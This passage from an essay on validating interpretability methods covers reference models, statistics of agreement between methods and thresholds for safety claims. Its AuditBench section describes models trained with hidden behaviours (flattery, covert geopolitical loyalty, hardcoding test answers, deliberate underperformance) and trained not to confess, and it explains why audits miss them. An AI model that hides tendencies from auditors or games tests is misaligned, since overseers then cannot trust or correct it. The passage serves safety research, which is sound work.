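### Models with built-in circuits

Positive controls within an ordinary model work only for things researchers already know are there. To test whether a method can find a whole mechanism, they need a model whose mechanism they chose. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, human-readable program into transformer weights. Because the weights follow from the program, researchers know exactly how the model works and can use it to calibrate their methods. But compiled models are unlike trained ones, and the paper says nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

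In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make the models more realistic, noting that most weights and activations in a compiled model are zero. Their collection has 86 small transformers that learned their weights through training but still follow a known circuit. For each model, they assigned the steps of the circuit to particular components and swapped activations during training. Swapping an assigned component's activations had to change the output as the circuit specified, while swapping any other component's had to leave the output the same.

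They then tested five methods for finding circuits on 16 of the models, and scored each method by how well it ranked connections in the circuit above those outside it.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Intervenes on connections and keeps those that matter | Best overall, level with attribution patching with integrated gradients |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | Estimates the effect of interventions from gradients along a path | No significant difference from ACDC |
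| Subnetwork probing on connections | Learns which connections it can mask | Close third |
| Subnetwork probing on components | Learns which components it can mask | Clearly worse than ACDC |
| Plain attribution patching | Estimates the effect of interventions from a single gradient | Poor |

Knowing the right answer made it possible to distinguish ACDC from subnetwork probing on components. The difference is very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.0004), and ACDC would score higher in about 74% of random pairings. An earlier comparison found the two about equally good, but it relied mainly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which may be incomplete or wrong.

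The right answer isn't perfectly certain even here. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead of swapping them, some components outside the circuit affected the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, although they also consider zeroing an unreliable test. A certified reference material would come with a figure for this uncertainty.

### Planted behaviours and blind audits

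For safety, it is often more important to know whether a model has a hidden tendency than which circuit produces it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some flatter users, some subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, and some give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing. Supervised fine-tuning gave the models examples of answers without a confession, while a method called KTO also penalised confessions.

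An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, without knowing the planted behaviour. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The table gives some of the results.

| What the agent could use in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with generated prompts (the model continues raw text) | 58.0% |
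| User sampling with generated prompts (the model writes the user's next message) | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts (someone else writes the start of the model's answer) | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Honesty steering (a direction for honesty, added to the activations) | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second language model to generate many varied prompts, and don't examine the internals of the model being studied. Without those prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat.

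Among the tools that look inside the model, the best were activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) and a form of steering based on confessions. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a model into word predictions, gave little benefit overall. Honesty steering did harm because models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults.

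The ranking depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned from documents and had supervised training against confession, but lowered it by about 4 points on models with KTO training. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on models that learned from conversations and then had KTO training.

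An audit tests the investigator as well as the tool, so a low success rate doesn't prove that the tool gives bad readings. In a model that cheats on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. But the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that such gaps may narrow as agents become more capable.

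Compared with laboratory practice, the main omission is a blank, which here would be a model with no planted behaviour. All 56 models have one, so the success rates don't measure how often an agent would accuse a harmless model. The scoring also allows nine wrong guesses out of ten. Running the same agent on models that went through similar training without a planted behaviour would measure its false alarms.

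Human teams have run similar audits. Sheshadri and colleagues describe one in which three of four teams found a hidden objective that the organisers had trained into a model. In another, teams with only chat access failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. These audits are the closest interpretability has to a comparison between laboratories, but a team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer.

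Blinding matters because researchers who know the answer can adjust a method until it produces that answer. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, developed their tools on 12 of the models. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes fixing predictions and thresholds before generating the test data. Bugaud used this procedure to test a proposed mechanism in small recurrent networks. The prediction separated cases almost perfectly on 300 new networks (0.97 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5), while 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their thresholds. Some of those 13 would have been easier to present as successes if the thresholds had not been set in advance.

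### Do built models behave like natural ones?

The main objection to reference models is that a method might work on them and fail on models that weren't built for testing. Making a reference model more realistic usually means giving training more freedom, so researchers know less about the mechanism it learned. Clinical chemists have a similar problem because manufacturers process the blood in reference materials to preserve it. For the materials that Linsinger and colleagues tested, the manufacturer burst the blood cells, added calcium and metals, and freeze-dried the result.

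A reference material is commutable if it behaves like real samples when two different methods measure it. Suppose method A is accurate, while method B reads 5 units low on patients' blood and 20 units low on the processed reference. A technician who calibrates method B with this reference will add 20 to every reading. Patients' results will then be 15 too high, when they were only 5 too low before. Chemists look for this problem by calculating

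difference in bias = (B − A on the reference) − (B − A on real samples)

which is −20 − (−5), or −15, in this example. The reference is commutable for these two methods if the difference is small enough not to matter. It may still be unsuitable for another pair.

In *Exploring the standardization of human nasal antibody measurements*, researchers used two methods to measure 30 nasal swabs and two candidate standards, and the standards behaved like the swabs. Concentrated blood serum did not, so it would have been a poor reference for nasal antibodies.

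This test is useful for interpretability because it doesn't require knowing the right answer for natural models. Researchers run two methods on natural models and on reference models, and check whether the methods differ in the same way on both. For circuits, they could measure chance-corrected agreement. If two methods reach a kappa of 0.7 on natural models but 0.2 on reference models, at least one method behaves differently on the reference models, and a ranking of methods based on those models may not hold for natural ones.

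Gupta and colleagues ran a similar test on 11 tasks. They applied ACDC to compiled models, their own models and naturally trained models, removed the components that ACDC rejected, and measured the remaining accuracy. Their own models followed the natural ones more closely than the compiled models did. This is good evidence that their models improve on compiled ones, but the test used only one method, and commutability depends on how two methods compare.

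Small gradients are another reason to doubt that the models are commutable for ACDC and plain attribution patching. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until they matched the circuit perfectly. They suggest that this could explain why some of the gradient-based methods did badly. If natural models have larger gradients, those methods may deserve a better ranking. This weakens the argument that the benchmark is a minimum standard, because a method that fails on these simple models can be expected to fail on large ones only if the simple models are easier for that method.

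The behaviours planted in *AuditBench* may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, while a behaviour that emerges in ordinary training might be more diffuse. Success rates also differed widely between training methods. Averaged over the tools, they ranged from 22.2% on the hardest type of model to 51.3% on the easiest, so one type of reference model can't represent all the others. Anyone who quotes a success rate for a tool should give a range like this, since nobody knows which type a future model will resemble.

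Testing for commutability can take a lot of work even in chemistry. *Experiences and challenges for EQA providers* recommends using at least 30 unprocessed patient samples and as many methods as possible, but calls the full procedure virtually impossible for the organisations that run comparisons between laboratories. Linsinger and colleagues used 42 clinical samples, and most of their assessments were still inconclusive. For lead in one material, they would have needed about 82,000 samples of the reference to meet their original tolerance. They widened the tolerance, added the extra uncertainty to the results, and judged the materials good enough to use.

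Interpretability researchers can easily copy a model, so sample size is less of an obstacle, but they may have no suitable natural models for comparison. Linsinger and colleagues could recruit smokers and metalworkers, whose blood was more likely to contain the metals, but nobody has a collection of models that developed secret loyalties by accident. Researchers could start with milder faults that arise in ordinary training, such as flattery, and check whether two methods' results relate to each other in the same way on natural and planted versions. If they do, that would support using planted flattery as a reference, but it would be weaker evidence about planted deception.

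## When is agreement between methods evidence that they are right?

Researchers rarely know the right answer for a natural model, so they often check one interpretability method against another. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that agreement between two very similar methods of measuring a psychological trait shows reliability, while agreement between two very different methods is evidence of validity. For example, two readings from one blood-pressure cuff could agree because the same fault affected both, but a cuff and a sensor inside an artery probably wouldn't share a fault.

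Neely and colleagues object to the common practice of citing a correlation between a new method's scores and those of an established method, such as integrated gradients, as evidence that the new method is faithful. They argue that there is no good reason to treat any established method as the standard. If integrated gradients is wrong about a model, a method that matches it is wrong too. They also argue that a ranking of words describes only a small part of a model's behaviour, so several rankings may be equally faithful, and two good methods could correlate poorly. In their view, researchers can use rank correlation to evaluate a method only when they have a correct ranking to compare its ranking with.

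This is a good argument against grading methods by how well they match a favoured one, but agreement can still be evidence. Suppose SHAP and LIME had both given chest pain the largest score for Patient 22. The cardiologist could count that as evidence that the model relied on chest pain, without treating either method as the standard. The evidence would be stronger if both methods were unlikely to give chest pain the largest score when the model hardly used it.

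### How shared errors weaken the evidence

Suppose 10% of models have some hidden behaviour, such as deliberately underperforming on tests. Two methods each flag 80% of the models that have it and 20% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the behaviour, and each method flags 80 of them along with 180 of the other 900. If one method flags a model, the chance that the model has the behaviour is therefore 80/260, or 31%.

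A second positive result may add a lot or nothing, depending on whether the two methods make their mistakes on the same models.

| Errors of the two methods | Real cases both flag | False alarms both raise | Chance that a model both flag has the behaviour | Share of all models on which the methods agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64 | 36 | 64% | 68% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 72 | 108 | 40% | 84% |
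| Identical | 80 | 180 | 31% | 100% |

The false alarms in the table come from the formula

P(both flag a harmless model) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

where q is each method's false-alarm rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With q = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.08, or 12% of the 900 harmless models. The same formula with 0.8 in place of q gives the real cases that both flag.

Here, shared false alarms make agreement weaker evidence. If only the false alarms had a correlation of 0.5 and the misses were independent, two positives would mean a 37% chance that the finding is correct. If only the misses had that correlation, the chance would be 67%, slightly higher than if both kinds of error were independent.

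As the last column of the table shows, the methods that agree most often provide the weakest evidence when they agree. Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) is 0.17 for the independent methods, 0.58 for the correlated ones and 1 for the identical ones. Two extremely accurate methods would also agree almost all the time, so a high coefficient can't distinguish accurate methods from methods that make the same mistakes.

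Using more methods doesn't necessarily help. Suppose that on half of the models all methods share one answer, which is right 80% of the time, and on the other half their errors are independent. Any two methods then have an error correlation of 0.5. If three methods all flag a model, the chance that it has the behaviour is 41%, barely more than with two. If ten methods all flag it, the chance falls to 34%. Ten methods with independent errors would rarely all agree, so the model is probably one on which they share an answer.

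Researchers could estimate the correlation by running both methods on models without the behaviour and counting how often both raise a false alarm. In this example, a joint false-alarm rate of 4% would suggest independence, and a rate of 12% would suggest a correlation of 0.5. This is another reason to build harmless reference models, which *AuditBench* lacks.

### A possible shared error in circuit discovery

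Many methods for finding circuits use the same basic test, which is whether a small set of components preserves the model's output when signals from the rest of the model are replaced. But the replacements also change the inputs to the components that remain. A circuit can therefore score well because it preserves the output under these changed inputs, even if it describes how the model normally works less accurately than another circuit does.

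Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this change context distortion. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits using two measures. The first was a standard faithfulness score, based on how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's. The second was how often, on new prompts, the circuit gave the full model's answer or, for one task, the correct answer. The circuits came from four search methods, including ACDC and attribution patching, on four language tasks. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

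Some reversals would occur without any distortion, because a small change in probabilities can flip an answer and a larger one can leave it unchanged. Many were also minor. When Geng and colleagues made circuits by swapping components in and out of published ones, the average loss from following the faithfulness score was 1 to 4 percentage points, as long as the replacement signals came from other prompts. On a task that involves completing a range of years, replacing signals with zeros raised the reversal rate from 4% to 53%, and the average loss was 26 points.

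To test whether distortion was a cause, they restored some of the full model's original signals in 100 persistent reversals, and 96 of the reversals disappeared. They selected both the cases and the signals, so the result shows that distortion contributes to the problem but not how often it does so. If several search methods maximise the same distorted score, they could return the same inferior circuit, and their agreement would make it look better supported than it is.

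### The Campbell–Fiske matrix

Psychologists have long had to separate what a test measures from the effects of the testing method. Campbell and Fiske mention a 1920 study in which ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. That seemed unreasonably high, and the likely explanation was a halo effect, where a rater's general impression of a teacher influences every rating.

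To detect such effects, Campbell and Fiske measure several traits with each of several methods and put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. They set four requirements:

1. Different methods should correlate substantially when they measure the same trait.
2. These correlations should be higher than those between different traits measured by different methods.
3. They should also be higher than those between different traits measured by the same method.
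4. The traits should be related to each other in the same pattern, whichever methods the researcher uses.

Campbell and Fiske found that in studies measuring several traits by several methods, the method typically mattered more than the trait. In data from 1934, for example, classmates' ratings of schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy had a correlation of only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Noise explains part of the low correlation, since the word-association test had a reliability of 0.28 and the ratings 0.82. Correcting for noise raises it only to about 0.27.

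A test can also fail by agreeing too well with tests of something else. Three parts of a social intelligence test correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, but the part on recognising mental states correlated at 0.47 with the vocabulary section of a test of general mental ability. The three parts had too little in common to show that social intelligence was a separate trait.

For circuits, behaviours take the place of traits. Suppose a researcher uses patching and masking to find circuits in GPT-2 Small for two behaviours, completing a sentence with the right name and completing a range of years. Each method selects 12 of the model's 144 attention heads for each behaviour. This invented matrix shows how many heads each pair of circuits shares. The diagonal shows the overlap when the researcher repeats a method with new prompts.

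| | Patching, names | Masking, names | Patching, years | Masking, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching, names | 11 | | | |
| Masking, names | 8 | 10 | | |
| Patching, years | 4 | 2 | 11 | |
| Masking, years | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

The circuits found by the two methods share 8 heads for names and 7 for years. Circuits found by the same method for different behaviours share only 4 or 5 heads, and circuits that differ in both method and behaviour share 2, close to the one expected by chance. This is good evidence that the methods are finding something specific to each behaviour.

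Now suppose the methods still share 8 heads for names, but each method's circuits for the two behaviours share 10, and circuits from different methods for different behaviours also share 8. The agreement about names would be the same as before, but it would no longer support a claim about a circuit for names. Both methods might be selecting heads that the model uses for everything, or favouring heads with some irrelevant property, such as large outputs. Someone who had studied only the names behaviour could not distinguish this case from the previous one.

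### What happens when researchers make these comparisons

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, report the most important comparisons, although they don't call their study a Campbell–Fiske test. They used both attribution patching with integrated gradients and RelP, which uses LRP, to look for circuits in five language models for six tasks, including addition and science questions. They kept the components that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the 1,000 examples for each task.

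When the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the layers that process each token separately), the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23. Attribution patching's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. These results fail the third requirement, because the circuits differed more between methods than between tasks.

For individual neurons within the MLP blocks, the two methods' overlap on the same task was lower, at 0.16, but circuits for different tasks had almost no neurons in common, except for two sets of questions from the same benchmark. Because different tasks shared so few neurons, the overlap of 0.16 is better evidence of a task-specific mechanism than the overlap of 0.23.

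Li and Subramani also tested specificity by switching circuits off. With attribution patching, switching off a task's own circuit of heads and blocks reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit. For circuits of neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. With RelP, the gaps were 5.4 points for heads and blocks and 26.8 points for neurons.

High overlap between tasks may be correct, since a model may use the same components for many tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six of attribution patching's circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Switching off the components that two tasks shared generally did a lot of damage, so they do matter to the model. Campbell and Fiske's matrix can't by itself show whether the tasks share a mechanism or the method favours certain components. Either way, finding those components again with a second method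 wouldn't show how the model does addition.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, built an explicit multitrait-multimethod matrix, but it compared scores that judge explanations rather than interpretability methods. They scored 200 concepts, half individual neurons and half sparse autoencoder features, mainly from the small language model Pythia-70M. Some scores were meant to measure faithfulness and others readability, which is how easily people can understand a concept. They first dropped four unreliable scores.

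The remaining faithfulness scores had an average correlation of about 0.5 with each other and correlations of 0.0 to 0.3 with the readability scores, as expected if the two groups measure different things. However, faithfulness scores agreed more when they were based on the same way of altering the model or of measuring the change in output. All of them also depend on altering activations and measuring the effect on the output, so their agreement could partly reflect a weakness of that procedure. Comparing them with readability scores wouldn't reveal such a weakness.

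### Triangulation

Researchers use "triangulation" to mean supporting a claim with several different kinds of evidence, much as surveyors can locate a distant point by sighting it from two places. The Mechanistic Validity framework (2026), a proposal published online, sets out what triangulation would require for claims about mechanisms inside a model. It has five levels of support, and *Verdict Tier 4* describes the second highest.

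The methods must fail in different ways, so that a flaw found in one doesn't invalidate the others. Researchers should state each method's assumptions and report how much the circuits found by the methods overlap, for example as a Jaccard score. They should separate the core, which every method finds, from components that only some find. The framework also requires evidence from other models or kinds of text, and at least three testable predictions, two of them confirmed by different methods. If the methods later turn out to share a hidden assumption, the claim drops a level.

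Under these rules, running one method twice with different settings is replication, not triangulation. Using two versions of patching also counts as close to replication, because both rely on the same assumptions about what an intervention shows.

In interpretability, the strongest candidate for agreement that counts as evidence is the work on induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue repeated text. After "Harry Potter" has appeared once, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. The evidence includes the heads' attention patterns, their weights, how they develop during training, and what happens when researchers remove them. These kinds of evidence are different enough that a problem with removing heads, for example, wouldn't affect an analysis of their weights.

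The framework's other main example is weaker. It is the core of a circuit for completing sentences with the right name, which the framework says was found by a manual analysis (Wang et al., 2022), ACDC, and attribution patching with integrated gradients. According to *Case Study*, another page of the framework, the manual analysis relied mainly on activation patching and on measuring each head's direct contribution to the output. ACDC also intervenes on the model, and attribution patching estimates the results of such interventions, so by the framework's own standard the agreement looks closer to replication than to triangulation.

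The framework's overlap figures also need caution and should not count as measured results. *Verdict Tier 4* gives a Jaccard score of 0.72 between manual analysis and ACDC in a sample verdict on induction heads, but does not trace it to a particular experiment. *Case Study* fills in one comparison of a Campbell–Fiske matrix with an estimate of about 0.61 and marks the others as unknown.

Reporting a core, meaning the parts that all the methods identify, is sensible and removes mistakes that only one method makes, but it keeps mistakes that all of them make. The core can also be too small to explain the behaviour. If a behaviour needs part A and either B or C, the core may be just A, which can't produce the behaviour alone.

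### How methods can agree without being right

Agreement between methods is evidence for a finding only if the methods would be less likely to agree if the finding were false. The basic LRP rule and gradient × input are algebraically equivalent in some ReLU networks, so there they give the same scores whether or not the finding is true, and running the second adds no evidence. Neely and colleagues similarly left comparisons between integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP, and between DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, out of their averages because each pair shares much of its calculation.

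Even the rule for breaking ties can create agreement. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared circuits from two versions of a model that they had trained to choose steps in simple proofs. The circuits' top ten attention heads overlapped heavily when a fixed rule decided between heads with equal scores, but far less when they broke ties at random. A rule such as "take the lowest-numbered head first" would pick many of the same heads in both models even if those heads scored no higher than others. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads also gave low overlap, sometimes close to chance. Sheng and Fu compared models, but a tie-breaking rule could also inflate agreement between two methods applied to one model.

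Averaging can raise agreement without removing shared errors. Suppose the variance of each method's scores is 100, of which 50 comes from the correct scores, 20 from an error that all the methods share, and 30 from an error specific to that method. Two methods then have a correlation of 0.70. If a researcher averages ten methods and a colleague averages ten others, the variance from specific errors falls to 3 in each average, and the two averages have a correlation of 70/73, or 0.96. Each average is more accurate than a single method, but its correlation with the correct scores is only 0.83. Averaging more methods would bring the correlation between the two averages arbitrarily close to 1, but their correlation with the correct scores could not exceed 0.85.

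Averaging scores from methods with different measurands is harder to justify. For the square-based box, averaging the integrated gradients and Shapley values scores gives 1.25 for height and 1.75 for width, which estimates neither method's measurand.

### Training a model so that explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, went further and changed the model. They trained small neural networks on three tables of data and penalised each network when gradient saliency and integrated gradients disagreed about its predictions:

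total loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

The disagreement term falls as the correlation between the two methods' scores rises. It uses a mixture of Pearson's and Spearman's correlations, because either can be low for explanations that people would consider similar. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training, and a higher λ puts more weight on agreement.

On California housing data that the network hadn't seen in training, setting λ = 0.5 raised the share of feature pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods that the penalty didn't include. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it rose from 56% to 79%.

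The cost in accuracy was usually small. The table gives average accuracy on test data, with a simple linear model for comparison.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 79.1% | 79.0% | 77.9% | 74.4% |
| California Housing | 84.9% | 83.2% | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| Electricity | 81.3% | 80.1% | 79.0% | 73.3% |

For California Housing, the loss of 1.7 points is about half of the network's advantage over the linear model. When the penalty used only Pearson's correlation at λ = 0.5, accuracy fell to 80.3%, below the linear model's.

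The networks also became more like linear models as λ increased, which Schwarzschild and colleagues measured by how well flat surfaces fit the networks' outputs. Linearity would be expected to increase agreement, because if the slope never changes, the slope at the input equals the average slope along a path. But it doesn't fully explain the result, since weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made the networks similarly linear while barely improving agreement.

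To check whether the explanations had become uninformative, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often at least one random feature reached a method's top five. On Bank Marketing and Electricity, no method got worse with λ = 0.5, and SmoothGrad's rate on Bank Marketing fell from 43.1% to 0.1%. On California Housing, five of the six methods got worse. Most of those changes were small, but SHAP's rate rose from 8.7% to 20.4%. They conclude that the training doesn't corrupt explanations. The results mostly support this, but the test is easy, and an explanation could ignore random features but still rank the real ones wrongly.

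Consensus training may be useful to someone who can accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for a model that is simpler to explain. It can't settle a disagreement about an existing model, because it produces a different model. Training for agreement also makes agreement likely whether or not the explanations are right, so the agreement is much weaker evidence that they are. Schwarzschild and colleagues themselves say that greater consensus doesn't inherently make a model more interpretable.

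### What disagreement can reveal

In the hidden behaviour example, if one method flags a model and the other doesn't, the chance that the model has the behaviour goes back to 10%, whether the methods' errors are independent or have a correlation of 0.5. But we may still learn something else about the model or the methods from the disagreement.

Suppose a probe predicts refusal accurately, but steering with the probe's direction doesn't change how often the model refuses. Joshi and colleagues point out that an earlier layer might represent a different concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. For example, harmful requests might tend to be rude, and the probe might be detecting rudeness. The researcher could then test polite harmful requests and rude harmless ones. If she had used only the probe, she might not have thought to separate harmfulness from rudeness.

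Disagreement between methods for finding circuits can point to backup components. *Case Study* describes heads in the name-completion circuit that become active when researchers remove the main ones. Because the backups compensate, removing a main head on its own can make it look less important than its direct contribution to the output suggests. If a head's removal effect and direct contribution disagree, researchers could test this explanation by removing the head together with its suspected backups.

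Methods that should agree are useful for finding faults. If the scores from the basic LRP rule and gradient × input differ by more than rounding error in a ReLU network without biases, there is a mistake in the code. Shared theory gives a looser check. Neely and colleagues found an average tau of only 0.17 between attention flow and their two SHAP approximations, even though other researchers had shown that attention flow is a Shapley value explanation. They conclude that nobody should assume methods are interchangeable because they share a theory, but not that any of the three is wrong.

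## How much agreement should a safety claim require?

A developer who runs two interpretability methods on a model eventually has to decide whether the results justify releasing it. If the methods' scores have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75, many researchers would look this up in a table of cut-offs, where 0.75 is high enough for tentative conclusions but too low for firm ones. Those cut-offs come from fields such as psychology and content analysis (the systematic coding of texts) and weren't designed for deciding whether to release an AI model.

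### Where the usual cut-offs come from

| Statistic | Common cut-offs |
|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.667 for tentative conclusions, 0.80 for firm ones |
| Kappa (Landis and Koch) | Above 0.20 fair, above 0.40 moderate, above 0.60 substantial, above 0.80 almost perfect |
| Intraclass correlation (Koo and Li) | 0.50 moderate, 0.75 good, 0.90 excellent |
| Reliability (Nunnally) | 0.70, 0.80 or 0.90, depending on the use |

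Researchers still use the bands for kappa that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977, although Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, which measures how well doctors agree about broken shoulders, describes the bands as arbitrary but well recognised in orthopaedics. According to *Inter-examiner reliability study of physical examination procedures to assess the cervical spine*, some medical researchers accept any kappa above 0.40 for tests in the clinic because a test with modest agreement can still help with a decision. *Reliability in evaluator-based tests* (Beckler, Thumser and colleagues, 2018) reports that people often apply Krippendorff's cut-offs of 0.667 and 0.80 knowing that the numbers are largely arbitrary.

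The psychologist Nunnally gave reasons for his cut-offs, but most people who cite him leave them out. According to *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* (Lance, Butts and Michels, 2006), his 1978 textbook accepted 0.70 in the early stages of research, when working with rough instruments saves time. He wanted 0.80 for basic research, which compares averages and correlations. For important decisions based on individual people's scores, he set a minimum of 0.90 and preferred 0.95. Lance and colleagues found 40 articles in leading organisational research journals that cited the book for the 0.70 cut-off, and only four were about early research or developing a new scale. They also traced a popular 0.70 cut-off for agreement within groups to a telephone call and one other original source.

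A decision about releasing one particular model resembles Nunnally's decisions about individuals, so by his reasoning 0.90 would be the minimum. He based this on the standard error of a score:

standard error = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

With a reliability of 0.90, the standard error is still almost a third of the standard deviation. *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) calls even the 0.80 and 0.90 rules misguided for measuring individuals and recommends looking at the standard error instead. Under a 0.90 rule, the blood-pressure monitor described earlier would pass among patients and fail among athletes, although its readings were equally precise in both groups.

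Any agreement coefficient is also an estimate. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) works through an example in which five people judged the tone of 40 newspaper articles, though not everyone judged every article. Alpha was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The probability that the true alpha was below 0.70 was about 1%, but the probability that it was below 0.80 was 95%. Hayes and Krippendorff argue that researchers should report these probabilities for whatever minimum their problem requires. They consider it irrelevant to test whether agreement is better than chance, because data can easily pass that test and still be too unreliable to use. *Which value aspects are relevant for the evaluation of medical devices?* applies a similar rule, from Gwet, to the Landis and Koch bands. Under this rule, a coefficient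 counts as "substantial" only if there is 95% confidence that the true value is in that band or higher.

### Limits that come from the decision

Medical laboratories start from the largest error that wouldn't harm a patient, and then check whether the instrument stays within it. A common formula is

total error = |bias| + 1.65 × standard deviation

Suppose an error of up to 20 micrograms of lead per litre of blood wouldn't change anyone's treatment. An instrument with a bias of 8 and a standard deviation of 5 has a total error of about 16, which is within that limit, but one with no bias and a standard deviation of 15 has a total error of about 25, which exceeds it.

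Drug developers have a comparable system in ICH M10, an international guideline on measuring drug concentrations in samples such as blood. When a laboratory using chromatography measures trial samples a second time, the two readings must differ by no more than 20% of their average for at least two-thirds of the samples. A trial that combines results from two methods must run both on the same samples and estimate the bias between them, but the guideline sets no single limit for that bias.

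Engineers who design emergency shut-off systems set a maximum probability of failure. For a protective system that rarely has to act, safety integrity level 2 means failing fewer than 1 in 100 times it is needed, and level 3 means fewer than 1 in 1,000. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach for AI in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Of the 210 AI safety benchmarks they reviewed, 79% relied mainly or entirely on simple pass or fail rates, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms.

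Beckler and colleagues chose a threshold for their agreement coefficient, alpha, by working back from the error they could tolerate. Three experts timed events in a video, and the average of their 300 measurements served as the reference. The researchers then simulated 4,900 evaluators by adding different amounts of bias and random error to the reference, and calculated alpha and the percentage error for each. They plotted error against alpha to find the worst error that could occur at any given alpha, then chose the alpha at which that error became acceptable. When they tested trained human evaluators, every one had an alpha above 0.9, well above the usual threshold of 0.80, but the new threshold still rejected one whose errors were too large.

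The same approach works for two interpretability methods. The table assumes that both methods' scores follow bell curves with the same average and spread, which makes alpha for numerical scores about equal to the correlation.

| Correlation | Cases where one method scores above average and the other below | Cases in one method's top 1% that are also in the other's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 27% | 24% |
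| 0.80 | 20% | 38% |
| 0.90 | 14% | 54% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 67% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 85% |

No single cut-off for agreement between methods suits every use of their scores. If a developer sends the 1% of answers with the highest deception scores to human reviewers, two methods with a "good" correlation of 0.80 would pick out mostly different answers. If she only wants to know whether one set of 10,000 answers is more deceptive on average than another, 0.80 may be plenty.

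### Claims that a property is present

It helps to check whether the methods can support a particular kind of claim before asking how much agreement it needs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares claims in interpretability papers with what the methods used could establish. It finds a gap in 53.5% of claims, for example where evidence of an association is used to support a claim about a cause. The figure falls to 47.0% without the cases that depend only on conventional wording. Language models classified the claims and treated cautious phrases such as "may encode" as full claims, so the true share of overclaiming is probably lower. Even perfect agreement between two probes wouldn't establish a causal claim, because both would provide only evidence of association.

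When the methods do fit the claim, the agreement required depends on what happens if the claim is wrong. In the earlier example, 10% of models have a hidden behaviour, and each of two methods flags 80% of those models and 20% of harmless ones. The table gives the chance that a model has the behaviour.

| Result | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
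| Both methods flag the model | 64% | 40% | 31% |
| Only one flags it | 10% | 10% | Never happens |
| Neither flags it | 0.7% | 1.8% | 2.7% |

Suppose releasing a model with the behaviour would be 20 times as bad as needlessly delaying a harmless one. The developer should then delay whenever the chance of the behaviour is above 1/21, or 4.8%. A flag from one method is enough to justify a delay, even if the other method disagrees, because the chance is then 10%. Requiring both methods to flag the behaviour before delaying would let through models with a 10% chance of having it.

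The rule should be much stricter for reassuring presence claims, such as a developer's claim that a model contains a mechanism that makes it refuse requests for help with biological weapons. For these claims, a false positive is the dangerous mistake. If the same numbers applied, two independent positive results would leave a 36% chance that the mechanism wasn't there. Each further independent positive multiplies the odds that it is there by four (80% divided by 20%), so it would take four positives in total to pass 95%. Improving one method is often more practical than finding three more with independent errors. With the same 80% detection rate but a false-positive rate of 1%, one positive result would give a 90% chance that the mechanism is there.

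Even if four methods correctly identify the same refusal mechanism on ordinary prompts, that mechanism may fail against a new jailbreak. A safety claim would still need tests on prompts that researchers didn't use to find the mechanism.

### Claims that a property is absent

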